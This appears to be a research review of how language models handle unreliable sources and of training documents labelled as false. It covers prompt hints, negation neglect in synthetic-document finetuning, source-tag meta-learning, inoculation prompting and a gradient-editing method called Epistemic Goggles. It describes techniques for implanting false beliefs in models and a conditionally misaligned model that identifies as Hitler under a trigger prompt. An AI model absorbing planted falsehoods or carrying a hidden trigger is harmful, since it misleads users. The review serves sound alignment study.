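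They measured the change in odds. If a model chooses X with probability p, the odds of X are p / (1 − p). On average, the dog's opinion multiplied these odds by about 11 in Qwen 3.5-2B and 8 in Gemma 4-E2B. If Qwen had chosen an answer half the time without the opinion, it would choose that answer about 92% of the time with it. A professor's opinion had a larger effect.

Nobody knows how much a dog's opinion should count, so Guo and colleagues also described a predictor with a stated accuracy. It is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, then determines how much its prediction should matter. If X is correct, the predictor names X with probability r. If X is wrong, it names X with probability (1 − r) / 3. The prediction should therefore multiply the odds of X by

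r ÷ [(1 − r) / 3] = 3r / (1 − r)

At 25% accuracy this factor equals 1, because the predictor is guessing. If the stated accuracy is 5%, the prediction gives the model a good reason to avoid X, because the predictor is nearly always wrong. Suppose the model would choose X half the time without a hint, so the odds are 1. The prediction should multiply the odds by 0.15 / 0.95, or about 0.16, which lowers the probability of X to 0.16 / 1.16, or about 14%.

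Both models moved towards X instead. At 5% accuracy, the prediction multiplied the odds of X by about 12.5 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma, averaged on the log scale. The table shows the probability Bayes' rule gives for an answer that starts at 50%, alongside how often the models chose X, averaged over 200 questions with different starting probabilities.

| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule, starting from 50% | Qwen chose X | Gemma chose X |
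|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| 0% | 0% | 79% | 73% |
| 5% | 14% | 84% | 71% |
| 25% | 50% | 85% | 72% |
| 75% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| 95% | 98% | 94% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 96% | 78% |

In the 0% row, the predictor is never right, which rules X out, yet both models chose X far more often than they did without a hint. Gemma hardly distinguished between a predictor that is always wrong and one that is always right. The calculation assumes that a model accepts the description of the predictor, but a model that doubted it could have ignored the prediction and answered as it did without a hint.

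The models could use a hint to rule out an answer when the hint explicitly said the answer was wrong. When the hint said a professor thought the answer was *not* X, the odds of X fell by a factor of about 22 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma. This doesn't show that the models can discount a bad source, since they were again following the professor's opinion. With the 0% predictor, they had to infer that X was wrong.

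Describing the source as "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" greatly weakened the hint but didn't reverse it. On average, in both models, the hint would still raise an answer's probability from 50% to about 61%. In one example of its written reasoning, Gemma treated the suggestion as an instruction it had to follow, while in another it rejected the answer because of who had suggested it.

Guo and colleagues also placed hints in a passage that supposedly came from an external question-and-answer page. They then added a sentence warning the model that the passage was untrusted and telling it not to rely on the passage's answer. The warning removed 43% to 53% of the change in log-odds, depending on the model and on whether the passage cited a professor or a dog. Nearly all the suggested answers in this test were wrong, so the remaining effect mostly pushed the model toward wrong answers.

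One possible cause is training that rewards models for agreeing with users. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny model on an artificial task, rewarding it equally for following an informative source and a worthless one, and it learned to follow both. They couldn't check whether this had happened to Qwen or Gemma because they had no access to those models' intermediate training stages. The Qwen and Gemma models they tested are also very small, with roughly two to four billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in larger models.

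### Judging a source and using the judgement

A model might follow a bad source because it misjudges the source as reliable, or despite judging it unreliable. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, separated these failures in 13 models of different sizes. They asked a question with a numerical answer, told the model that a news site had reported a certain figure, and asked again. The figures ranged from one third to three times the true value, and the 132 news sites varied in reliability and popularity.

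A site's reliability had almost no effect on how much it changed the models' answers. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared two sites that gave the same figure for the same question. The more reliable site changed the model's answer more in only 51% to 52% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Popularity had a slightly larger effect than reliability, but it was also small.

The team then asked the models to rate each site's reliability before answering again. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with an established measure of reliability (1 would be perfect agreement), so they were only partly accurate. The size of the change in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.46 with the ratings, so the answers only partly reflected them. Teaching a model more about news sites would improve only the accuracy of its ratings. Asking for a rating probably also made the models use their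 judgement more than usual, since it raised the correlation between the size of the change and the sites' actual reliability from about 0.03 to 0.09.

Larger and newer models were better at keeping a correct answer when shown a false figure, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. GPT-5 kept its correct answers 92% of the time, compared with 53% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model that can already give the right figure can reject a wrong one without considering its source.

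### Recognising a false claim and still using it

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) removed that advantage by generating documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters, in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous rants. The models had no knowledge of these subjects, so they could judge the claims only by their source. When asked separately, every model could identify which sources were better.

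In one task, the only relevant document came from an untrustworthy source. The models had instructions in the prompt to disregard such sources and to say "I don't know" if they had nothing better. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 still gave the document's figure at least 99% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so between 37% and 71% of the time, depending on the type of source. The models were much better at disregarding the untrustworthy source when a reliable document gave a different figure. In that case, o3 gave the reliable figure more than 90% of the time for all but one pair of sources.

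For example, while producing a summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is "not a factual source" and that it would use the story only if something else supported it. Nothing else did, but its draft still mentioned that the agency might run grant programmes, and the final summary named the story's invented Climate Resilience Grant Program. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may keep track of such warnings better.

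Sutradhar and Roger found signs of the same gap inside a model, using a method that translates activations into the words they make more likely. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared far more often in these translations when the untrained Qwen3-8B had just read a false fact in the tag than when it had just read a true one. Yet the same model followed false facts in 30% of its responses.

A model can therefore recognise that a claim is false and still be substantially influenced by it. Guo and colleagues' warning removed only about half of a hint's influence, even though both were in the same prompt. How much this matters depends on what else the model knows. If an unreliable baker recommends 450°F, the model can fall back on the 350°F it already knows, but it has no such knowledge to use when the baker describes an invented institute. The models in the SMeL Test usually repeated claims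 of this second kind.

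## Training on documents that say the claim is false

A warning in a training document, unlike one in the prompt, is not in the input when the model answers a question. It can help only if it changes what the model learns from the rest of the document, and often it doesn't. The tendency of a model to learn a claim as true from training text that labels it false is called *negation neglect*.

### Warnings in synthetic documents

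Slocum and colleagues added a warning to the top of every document they used for SDF. In the generic version, they wrote that the document was synthetic and that someone had put it in the training data to make language models believe something false. In a longer version, they also summarised the false universe context and pointed out which parts were untrue. They then questioned the trained models without any warning in the prompt.

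Both warnings lowered belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. Belief again fell only for egregious claims when Slocum and colleagues used a prefix that called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan", so the weak effect on plausible claims wasn't just due to inconspicuous wording.

The team also trained some models on chats between a user and an assistant, in case models are less likely to believe claims in conversations than in documents. A warning at the start of the user's message reduced belief in egregious claims slightly more than one at the start of the assistant's reply. Neither warning changed belief in the plausible claims.

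Explaining the method to the model did not reduce its belief in the claim either. In one experiment, the team trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF before implanting a claim in the usual way. In another, they put the blog post in the system prompt of a model that already held the false belief.

Yet when Slocum and colleagues asked models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warning and recognised that the documents were false. The team suggests that models either don't use this ability during training or use it and learn the claim anyway. Their question can't show which explanation is right, because it tests whether a model can recognise a warning in a document it is reading. To find out whether the model's weights retained anything from the warning, researchers could ask the trained model, without showing it a document, where it had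 come across the claim and whether that source was reliable.

Models also learn claims from documents that carry no warning but look artificial to them. The original Llama model rated the training documents for most claims as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with a warning, but it came to believe the claims after training on them. Models that had learned a claim rated the documents about it as more realistic than the original model had, and for some plausible claims, as more realistic than ordinary web pages. Ratings from a model that already believes a claim are therefore an unreliable measure of how artificial its training documents look.

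Where the warnings did lower belief, the belief rate can't show whether the models learned to reject the claims or just learned very little from the documents.

### The same effect in a smaller model

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman independently measured the effect on Qwen3-8B as a baseline for a training method meant to prevent it. Text before and after each training document stated in strong terms that the document's contents were untrue. Penman then counted how many of the trained model's answers treated the claim as false.

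Two of the four scenarios used about 10,000 documents each, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. One set said that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and the other described an invented dentist in Portland. The remaining two scenarios covered 24 invented novelists and 50 invented entities from different fields. For each novelist or entity, Penman trained a separate model for 20 steps on one paragraph and five paraphrases of it.

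| Scenario | Answers that treated the claim as false, unlabelled documents | The same, documents labelled as fictional |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran | 22% | 22% |
| Dentist | 30% | 0% |
| Novelists | 1% | 1% |
| Mixed entities | 7% | 12% |

The labels helped only with the mixed entities, and only by five percentage points. On average across the four scenarios, the models treated the claim as false in about 9% of answers after training on labelled documents and 15% after training on unlabelled ones. Most of that difference comes from the dentist scenario, where the unlabelled result varied widely with the order of the documents (95% confidence interval 10% to 50%), so the averages don't show that labels make belief stronger.

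Penman scored strictly, counting an answer as belief if it took the claim for granted, for example by inventing opening hours for the dentist's practice. This catches belief that a direct question would miss, but a model that had never heard of the dentist might also invent opening hours. The results during training are more convincing. Penman tested the model every five steps in the Sheeran and dentist scenarios. Its answers started close to the untrained model's neutral ones and drifted toward belief as it saw more documents, and the labels did little to slow this.

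The two studies' results match for plausible claims but differ for absurd ones. Slocum and colleagues found that warnings reduced belief in egregious claims, whereas Penman's labels made no difference to belief in the implausible Sheeran claim. Penman used a much smaller model, different questions and a different scoring rule, any of which could explain the discrepancy.

### Why training can ignore a warning

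Models make much better use of such warnings in a prompt than in a training document. Penman slightly overstates this in saying that models have no trouble with them in a prompt, since Guo and colleagues found that small models followed a predictor described as never right. The way training measures success helps explain the difference between prompts and training documents.

In this example with invented numbers, every training document starts with a warning and then says that bakers set the oven to 450°F. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Before training, the model gives "450" a probability of 1% at that point, so the loss is −ln 0.01, or 4.61. After training, the model might believe the claim outright, or it might expect it only in documents that start with a warning.

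| | Believes the claim outright | Expects the claim only after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "450" in a document with a warning | 90% | 90% |
| Loss on that token | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Probability of "350" in an ordinary recipe | 5% | 90% |
| Loss on that token | 3.00 | 0.105 |

Both models reduce the loss on the documents with warnings by the same 4.5, so those documents don't favour either one. Only other text can penalise the model that believes the claim outright. If one document in ten were an ordinary recipe that gave 350°F, the average loss would be 0.39 for that model and 0.105 for the other, so training should favour the one with the lower loss.

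Such text may be rare in practice. Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 web pages on all kinds of subjects. If four of them gave a baking temperature, the average loss over those four pages and 40,000 documents with warnings would differ by only about 0.0003. No other text mentions an invented dentist, so in that case the difference would be zero.

Training not only allows outright belief but often produces it, probably because what a model learns in one context carries over to similar contexts. Suppose the model's score for "450" is w·h, where h is the activation vector at that point in the text and w is a vector of weights for that token. A training step on a document with a warning adds a multiple of h to w, making it w + ch. In an ordinary recipe with activation vector h′, the score for "450" then rises by c(h·h′). If both vectors have length 1 and the warning changes the activations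 only slightly, h·h′ might be 0.9, and the score in the ordinary recipe would rise by 90% as much as in the document with the warning. To confine the claim to documents with warnings, the model would have to rely on features that appear only after a warning, and doing so would barely reduce the loss.

The same reasoning suggests why warnings might help more with egregious claims. A warning makes false text less surprising, so the model needs to change less to predict it. The next example uses log-odds, which are positive when the false answer is more likely than the true one and negative when it is less likely. It assumes that training continues until the log-odds reach +3 in documents with a warning.

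| Log-odds of the false answer | Egregious claim | Plausible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, without a warning | −8 | −2 |
| Before training, after a warning | −3 | −1 |
| Increase needed to reach +3 after a warning | 6 | 4 |
| Increase that carries over (90%) | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| After training, without a warning | −2.6 | +1.6 |

The model ends up favouring the truth by about 13 to 1 on the egregious claim, but the falsehood by about 5 to 1 on the plausible one. If the training documents had no warnings, it would favour both falsehoods. This is only a possible explanation, and the Sheeran result doesn't fit it well.

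Penman tentatively suggests another explanation, that the warning contains few tokens compared with the document. A short warning does contribute little to the loss, and almost nothing once the model can predict its wording. But the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation, because Slocum and colleagues' longer warning summarised the entire false story and still had little or no effect on plausible claims.

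### Changing how the denial is worded

A warning at the top leaves every false sentence in the document unchanged. Putting the denial in the sentence itself might work better, because "not" then appears right next to the claim. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried this on a small scale in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024). They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model on statements that an alias "is" or "is not" a particular person.

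When they asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it named the person in the statement more often if the statement had used "is" than if it had used a denial. But this difference did not appear when they asked about the person's attributes, such as the country where the person had lived. The denial therefore affected answers to the question most like the training text, but not to questions that required the model to use the information. The team mentions this only in a footnote, without numbers. Statements of this kind are also a poor test of denial because, like "a twyrin is not a doctor", they leave almost every other possibility open.

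A document could instead attribute the claim to a novelist or include an expert's rebuttal, which is closer to how people usually write about false claims. In informal finetuning experiments, both approaches at first seemed to reduce belief more than a bare statement that the document is false, but much of the difference came from the exact phrasing, or from the model learning to disbelieve the one claim in the experiment. A better test would apply the same attributions and rebuttals to many claims, including true ones, to see whether the model had learned to respond to the framing.

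### Learning which label to trust

However, models don't learn equally from all training text. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main experiment, models learned to give more weight to text with one label than to text with another, even though both labels were random strings.

The experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on text about 4,000 famous people, each given a random alias. A "definition" was a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Separate training examples contained questions that used the alias, such as "What did xyz do?", and their answers.

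In the first stage, the team tagged each definition as reliable or unreliable. The answers about an alias always fitted the person named in a reliable definition and never fitted the person named in an unreliable one. For example, an unreliable definition might identify "abc" as Socrates, while the answer to a question about where abc had lived was the UK. Definitions and questions appeared in separate training examples, so the model could learn which tag was reliable only by connecting them.

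In the second stage, the team trained the model on definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but without questions or answers. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The team then asked the model about the new aliases and counted how often its answers fitted the person in the definition.

The model's answers matched a definition more often when it had the reliable tag, so the first stage had changed how the model learned in the second. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*, because the model learns how to learn without an algorithm designed to teach it to. They describe the difference as "small but significant", based on 20 runs with different random tags and aliases. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model answered fewer of those questions correctly overall.

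During training, the loss on the definitions was almost identical for the two tags, but the model used definitions with one tag more when answering questions. Similarly, the two models in the baking example have the same loss on the training documents but different beliefs.

The effect depended on how well the tag predicted reliability. When the tag was right only half the time in the first stage, it made no difference to what the model learned. When it was right 95% of the time, it influenced the model more than the evidence about individual aliases did. The model was more likely to accept a definition that had the reliable tag but contradicted the answers than one that had the unreliable tag but agreed with them.

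The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size. The team also found it in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. The effect didn't depend on knowledge from earlier training, since a small model trained from scratch on a number puzzle also showed it, though weakly.

Some of the results resemble negation neglect. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on questions about aliases with unreliable definitions than on those about aliases with no definition. It had absorbed some of the false definitions even though they made the training questions harder to answer. When the definitions appeared in the same prompt as the questions, the model learned to ignore the unreliable ones.

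It is also unclear whether the model learned to trust the reliable tag. When the team introduced a third tag in the second stage, the model named the person behind an alias more often for definitions with this unfamiliar tag than for those with the reliable one. The team doesn't know why, and the result reversed when they combined both stages into one. The model may have learned to distrust the unreliable tag more than it learned to trust the reliable one, but that wouldn't explain why it did better with the unfamiliar tag than with the reliable one.

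### An earlier experiment with two news sources

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) reported a much clearer preference in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot's task differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unattributed descriptions that agreed with one of the two sources. They varied how often these descriptions agreed with TechNews, then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots.

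| How often the descriptions without a source agreed with TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

In the third row, the model would have given TechNews's version 75% of the time if it had only copied the proportions in its training data. It did so 92% of the time, so it had mostly settled on the better source. In the last row, neither source was better, but the model still slightly favored TechNews.

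Berglund and colleagues' test was easier than Krasheninnikov and colleagues' because the model only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues required the model to act on the more reliable description, for example by answering in German, their early results were inconclusive. The model might also have learned only that descriptions without a source usually repeat TechNews, which would produce the same answers even if it had no general tendency to believe what TechNews reports.

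### How training could favour one source

Krasheninnikov and colleagues investigated two possible mechanisms. One involves gradients. The gradient of the loss on a training example is the direction in which changing the weights would increase that loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If g_d is the gradient for a definition and g_q the gradient for a question about the same alias, a small step of size η on the definition changes the loss on the question by approximately

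−η(g_d · g_q)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, g_d · g_q is positive, and learning the definition also makes the model better at answering the question. When they are perpendicular, the product is zero, and the model learns to predict the definition without becoming any more likely to use it.

According to the *gradient alignment* hypothesis, the first stage makes these gradients more similar for definitions with the reliable tag. The team tested this by measuring the angle between the gradients after the first stage, using aliases the model hadn't yet seen. The gradients were better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag.

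The cause of the alignment is less clear. Training usually computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and theoretical work suggests that this favours weights for which different examples have similar gradients. The effect should therefore shrink as batches get larger. It did, and it practically disappeared when each step used nearly all the data. But the models also became less accurate in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

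Under the *selective retrieval* hypothesis, the model stores both reliable and unreliable definitions but learns to retrieve only the reliable ones when it answers. The team tested this by using a linear probe to predict, from the model's activations during a question, which tag the alias's definition had carried. When definitions followed the usual order of tag, alias and name, the probe could not predict the tag, or even whether the alias had a definition at all. The model therefore probably wasn't using a remembered tag to select which definitions to retrieve.

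The probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag, perhaps because the model then had to predict the tag from the alias during training, which would link the two in its weights. The model never has to predict a warning at the top of a document from the claim, because the warning comes first. However, Penman also put a label after each document, and that wasn't enough to prevent belief.

Another interpretation is that the model learned to read one tag as "is" and the other as "is not". Krasheninnikov, in a July 2024 summary with the same title as the paper, objects that this wouldn't explain why a tag's meaning changes what the model learns, since the model could use that meaning only to understand the text in front of it.

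If a model stored a definition with its unreliable tag and could retrieve both, it might be able to say what the source claimed and why the claim was doubtful. Gradient alignment would only make the definition influence its answers less. The model would then be closer to not knowing the claim than to rejecting it, and the failed probe is some evidence for this. Asking for the name behind an alias can't distinguish ignorance from rejection, because a model that had forgotten the name and one that rejected it could both fail to give it.

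### Why credible sources made little difference

If models can learn whom to trust, documents from credible sources should implant claims better. Slocum and colleagues tested this by rewriting their documents in four ways, including one version with only real, well-known people and institutions, one with fictional but believable ones, and one with every affiliation and other sign of credibility removed. None of these changes made a clear difference to the models' belief in the claims.

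The fourth version replaced technical language with everyday language and somewhat lowered the model's belief on some tests. The drop was largest when the model had to choose between full, highly technical descriptions of the true and false worlds. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the drop may have had nothing to do with credibility.

These results are compatible with those from the experiments with tags, because the training data differed. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes learning about sources as a form of abduction, or inference to the explanation that best fits the evidence. A model can infer that one source is more reliable than another if other training data confirms the first and contradicts the second. Krasheninnikov et al. and Berglund et al. both supplied such data. Slocum et al.'s documents all supported the same claim, so the model would have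 had to rely on its earlier training to judge a famous institute more trustworthy than an invented one.

The model's earlier training may not have taught it much about judging sources. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that models often don't process several documents together during training, let alone several on the same subject. A reliable article and an unreliable post about the same event come up at different times, so anything the model learns about the two sources has to build up through separate changes to the weights. Ahdritz and Kleiman think that models trained on documents labelled with their web domain may get better at judging sources, but so far researchers have tried this only in small models.

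Heavy repetition could also hide a small effect. In the second stage of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the model saw each definition ten times. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, usually trained on 40,000 documents, and found that models already believed many of the more plausible claims after 10,000. If a famous name made each document slightly more persuasive, the difference might be visible after a few hundred documents but not after 40,000.

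Finally, none of the four versions used sources with a bad reputation. The comparison ranged from famous institutions to no institutions, and a document without an affiliation isn't necessarily suspicious. The Makebelievistan prefix came closer, but Makebelievistan was a new name with no record of being wrong. Researchers could give it such a record by training a model on Makebelievistan documents about other subjects, alongside ordinary documents that contradict them, before introducing the claim about baking at 450°F.

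## Training methods that keep the claim out of belief

Slocum and colleagues found one kind of label that did prevent belief. They trained models on chats in which the assistant presented a false claim as true. Each chat began with a system prompt that summarised the false story, said it was false, and told the model that it "must pretend as if these facts are true". After training, they questioned the models as usual, without the prompt. The models didn't believe any of the claims, including the plausible ones that models had believed despite written warnings.

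The same instruction worked less well at the top of plain documents. It prevented belief in egregious claims and made models favour the false world less when they compared full descriptions of both worlds, but only the chats prevented belief in every category. One reason may be that an instruction to pretend applies more naturally to the assistant's replies, which are the model's own part of the conversation, than to a news article by someone else. Chats also implant claims less effectively when the loss covers only the assistant's replies, so the format might explain part of the difference.

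### How pretending could protect a model

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction puts the model into a role, so training mostly changes how the model plays that role and leaves its honest answers unchanged.

In the earlier calculation with activation vectors, a warning left h·h′ at 0.9, so 90% of the change carried over to an ordinary recipe. If playing a role alters the activations enough to lower h·h′ to 0.2, only 20% of the change carries over.

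Alternatively, the model may have almost nothing left to learn. The system prompt already contains the false story, so a model that follows the prompt would predict "450" before any training. If the model gives that token a probability p, training pushes the token's score up with a strength of 1 − p. The push is 0.99 at p = 1%, but only 0.05 at p = 95%. The update would then be so small that no role has to absorb it. However, Slocum and colleagues' longer warning also summarised the false story, and it barely reduced belief in plausible claims. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because that warning appeared in documents and included no instruction to act on the story.

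Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the instruction to pretend but leaving the story out of the prompt, so that the model has to learn about the frozen butter from the chats. If training changes only the role the model plays, the trained model should describe the frozen butter when told to pretend again, but still set a real oven to 350°F. If the story in the prompt was all that kept the model from believing the claim, the model should now come to believe the claim.

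Similar experiments on behaviour are called *inoculation prompting*. Researchers ask for an unwanted trait in the prompt during training and remove the prompt afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a version with invented roles. The researchers first trained a model to answer in capital letters when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish under the Alice prompt. With a neutral prompt, the model became more likely to answer in Spanish without the capitals. The Alice prompt doesn't mention capitals, so it must have worked through what the model had learned about Alice. But the role also made the capitals easier to predict, so the result fits both explanations.

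*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any distinctive training prompt would protect a model from learning a trait. The researchers trained a model on malicious answers and had a judge rate how "evil" its later answers were, from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 without protection and 31.6 when the training prompts had asked for evil answers. Random sentences and neutral instructions left 97% and 95% of the trait, so the prompt generally has to call for the behaviour. The prompts asking for evil answers also lowered the loss on the malicious answers, as expected if the model had less to learn.

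Grant and colleagues then found that, with the evil prompts, the gradient pushed the model's activations much less in the direction associated with evil answers. But the prompts protected the model just as well when the researchers removed that part of the gradient altogether, so the smaller push can't be the whole explanation. Much of the remaining trait also disappeared when they changed the system prompt at test time, which means the model had partly tied the trait to its training context.

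*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that the trait was still there after training. The training prompt asked for answers a well-known 20th-century person might have given. With that prompt, the trained models identified as Adolf Hitler 90% of the time, and close paraphrases also produced high rates. Without a prompt, none of them did. A model that stored the baking claim this way could recount it inside the role but might know nothing about it outside, which would be closer to pretending than to rejecting the claim.

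These experiments are about traits, which may not behave like facts. Sutradhar and Roger provide some evidence on facts. In their training, each false fact appeared in a tag before the documents about it, with no instruction to pretend. When they trained on these documents alone, the model scored 0.56 on belief even when tested without the tag. Mixing in ordinary chats kept belief without the tag at the untrained model's level, but only at the lowest of three learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). So putting the claim in the prompt wasn't enough to keep the model from believing it. Training on ordinary chats probably helped by penalising the model when the false facts affected its answers elsewhere.

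Probing a model's activations could test the role explanation more directly. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of several historical figures. They then applied truth probes to false statements that the figure would have believed, such as the idea from Darwin's time that an invisible ether carries light. Training moved the probe scores for these statements only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. A more intensive method of character training moved them 12%, and the model defended the statements 62% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% under the first method. A role can therefore change what a model says much more than what it represents as true, though less reliably as training becomes more intensive. But Sturgeon and colleagues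 kept the role's prompt in place during these tests, and testing Slocum and colleagues' explanation would require applying the probes after removing it.

### Changing the gradient instead of the text

Penman's *Epistemic Goggles* leaves the training documents unlabelled and edits the gradients during finetuning. A small neural network, the Goggles module, makes these edits so that the model learns the documents' content together with a chosen epistemic frame, such as fiction.

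Penman built the module for LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B. With an adapter, a layer turns its input vector h into the output

y = Wh + BAh

and training changes only A and B. For each token t, training produces an error vector g_t, which measures how the loss would change with each number in y. The gradients for the two matrices are sums over the tokens:

gradient for A = Σ (Bᵀg_t) h_tᵀ

gradient for B = Σ g_t (A h_t)ᵀ

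Each term multiplies a column of numbers by a row of numbers, which gives a matrix of the same shape as A or B.

The module takes three inputs for each token: h_t, g_t, and a compressed version of the adapter's current output BAh_t. From these it computes two vectors for each matrix. One is short, with 16 numbers to match the adapter's rank. The other is a weighted combination of 32 learned directions and is as wide as the layer. Multiplying the two gives a matrix, and averaging these matrices over all the tokens in the document gives the edit R. The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, then uses

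gradient + R

in place of the gradient. The loss and the documents stay the same. Since the edit is an addition, it can make a change that the documents alone would not produce, or cancel part of one that they would.

### Training the module on one claim

Penman first trains the module on many invented subjects so that it learns which edits produce the frame. One of these subjects could be the baking institute that recommends 450°F.

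The teacher is a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B, prompted to treat the material about the institute as fictional. It answers questions about the institute and unrelated matters. The student is another copy of the model with a new adapter. In the *inner loop*, the student trains for 20 steps on nine documents about the institute, none of which mentions that it is fictional. The module edits the gradient at each step.

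The student then faces the same questions with no frame in its prompt. Penman compares its predictions with the teacher's, token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p_student × ln(p_student / p_teacher)

The sum runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose the question is whether the institute exists, and the teacher gives "No" a probability of 95% and "Yes" 5%. A student that has come to believe the institute exists might give "No" 20% and "Yes" 80%, for a divergence of 1.91. If better edits had led the student to give "No" 90% and "Yes" 10%, the divergence would be 0.02.

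The *outer loop* changes the module to reduce

loss = KL on questions about the claim + λ × KL on unrelated questions

with λ set to 1. The second term penalises a module that teaches the student to call everything fictional. To work out how the edits affected the answers, the method replays two stretches of the student's training, each three steps long, and traces the loss back through the edits. It then updates the module and moves on, either continuing with the same adapter or starting a new one.

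The practice runs get longer as the module improves, from 20 steps to as many as 300. When Penman tried to start with long runs or lengthen them quickly, training failed. Training each module takes 700 outer steps and about 190 GPU-hours.

After that, the module stays fixed. To teach the model about the invented Portland dentist, Penman trains a fresh adapter on the dentist documents with the module attached. This step needs no teacher and no questions about the dentist. The outer loop has already penalized outright belief, though only on other claims, whereas documents with warnings provide no such penalty.

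### Comparison with in-context distillation

A simpler way to use the same teacher is *in-context distillation*, which trains a model to answer without a prompt as it would with one. Penman's version trains the student on the documents and on the teacher's answers at the same time:

loss = document loss + β × KL on questions about the claim

The results were nearly the same whether β was 0.5, 1 or 2. This method needs new questions and teacher answers for every claim. Penman tried it only on Ed Sheeran's supposed Olympic victory and the dentist, because covering the 74 novelists and mixed entities would have taken about a thousand more questions.

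Penman trained a second module with a different frame, in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planted the documents to see whether a model would absorb false claims. The table shows how often each method's models treated the claim as false at the end of training.

| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 22% | 30% |
| Ordinary finetuning, documents labelled as fictional | 22% | 0% |
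| In-context distillation | 90% | 100% |
| Goggles, fiction frame | 90% | 76% |
| Goggles, planted-test frame | 99% | 90% |

Across all four scenarios, Goggles reached about 91%, compared with 9% for labelled documents. The models started to treat the claims as false early in training and kept doing so through the end of the 656-step run, which was more than twice as long as the longest practice run.

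In-context distillation did as well as the fiction module on the Sheeran scenario and better on the dentist one, so Goggles isn't needed to teach a frame for one known claim. But distillation trains directly on questions about that claim, while a Goggles module has to apply the frame to subjects it wasn't trained on. The module's training did include other scenarios from the same collection, so the Sheeran and dentist scenarios were not entirely new to it. The reported margins of error come from shuffling the documents for one fixed module, so they don't show how much the results would vary if Penman retrained it.

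The models kept their general abilities. After training on Sheeran, they scored between 70% and 72% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, depending on the method. The untrained model scored 70%. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, they scored between 45% and 49%, compared with 43% for the untrained model. These differences are within the margin of error.

Penman also changed parts of the module to see which ones mattered.

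| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 learned direction instead of 32 | Stable training, but only 26% resistance on the novelists |
| Practice runs of at most 20 steps | 15% resistance on Sheeran, and 12% and 4% on the two ability tests |
| The average token as input instead of each token | Module training failed |
| No information about the adapter's current output | Module training failed |
| Simple linear maps instead of nonlinear ones | Module training failed |
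| KL divergence in the opposite direction | Better on the dentist, similar elsewhere, less stable training |

The second row shows why the practice runs have to get longer. A module that had edited only the first 20 steps did fairly well on short tests but ruined the model over 656 steps.

### Training back toward the claim

A model is of little use if it stops rejecting a claim after training on a few more articles that repeat it. Penman therefore finetuned the models further in a way that pushed them back toward the claim. The frame from Goggles persisted, while the effects of earlier methods wore off.

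This matters because a developer can't remove every repetition of a false claim from later training data. It also means the frame has to be right from the start. The method doesn't check whether a document is true, so a module would presumably teach a model to call a real dentist fictional just as readily, and later documents might not easily correct the mistake.

### Does the model know that the claim is false?

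The planted-test frame provides the best evidence for rejection. When asked whether the content was real, the model almost always attributed it to a planted test, but it never did so on neutral questions. In the dentist scenario, where every question brought up the claim, 79% of the answers that treated the claim as false mentioned its supposed source. In the Sheeran scenario, where many questions didn't bring up the claim, only 10% of such answers did. A model that rejects a claim should behave like this, explaining where the claim came from when that is relevant and otherwise just giving the right answer.

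The evidence that the model remembers the claims is weaker. Penman asked five questions about each claim and sorted the answers by whether they accepted the claim, treated it as false, treated it as false and named its source, or made no sense. None of these categories measures how many details the model remembers. If a model names the real winner of the 100 metres, the answer counts as resistance even if the model has forgotten the story about Sheeran. In the dentist scenario, the question supplies the dentist's name, so the model could call him fictional without remembering anything else about him.

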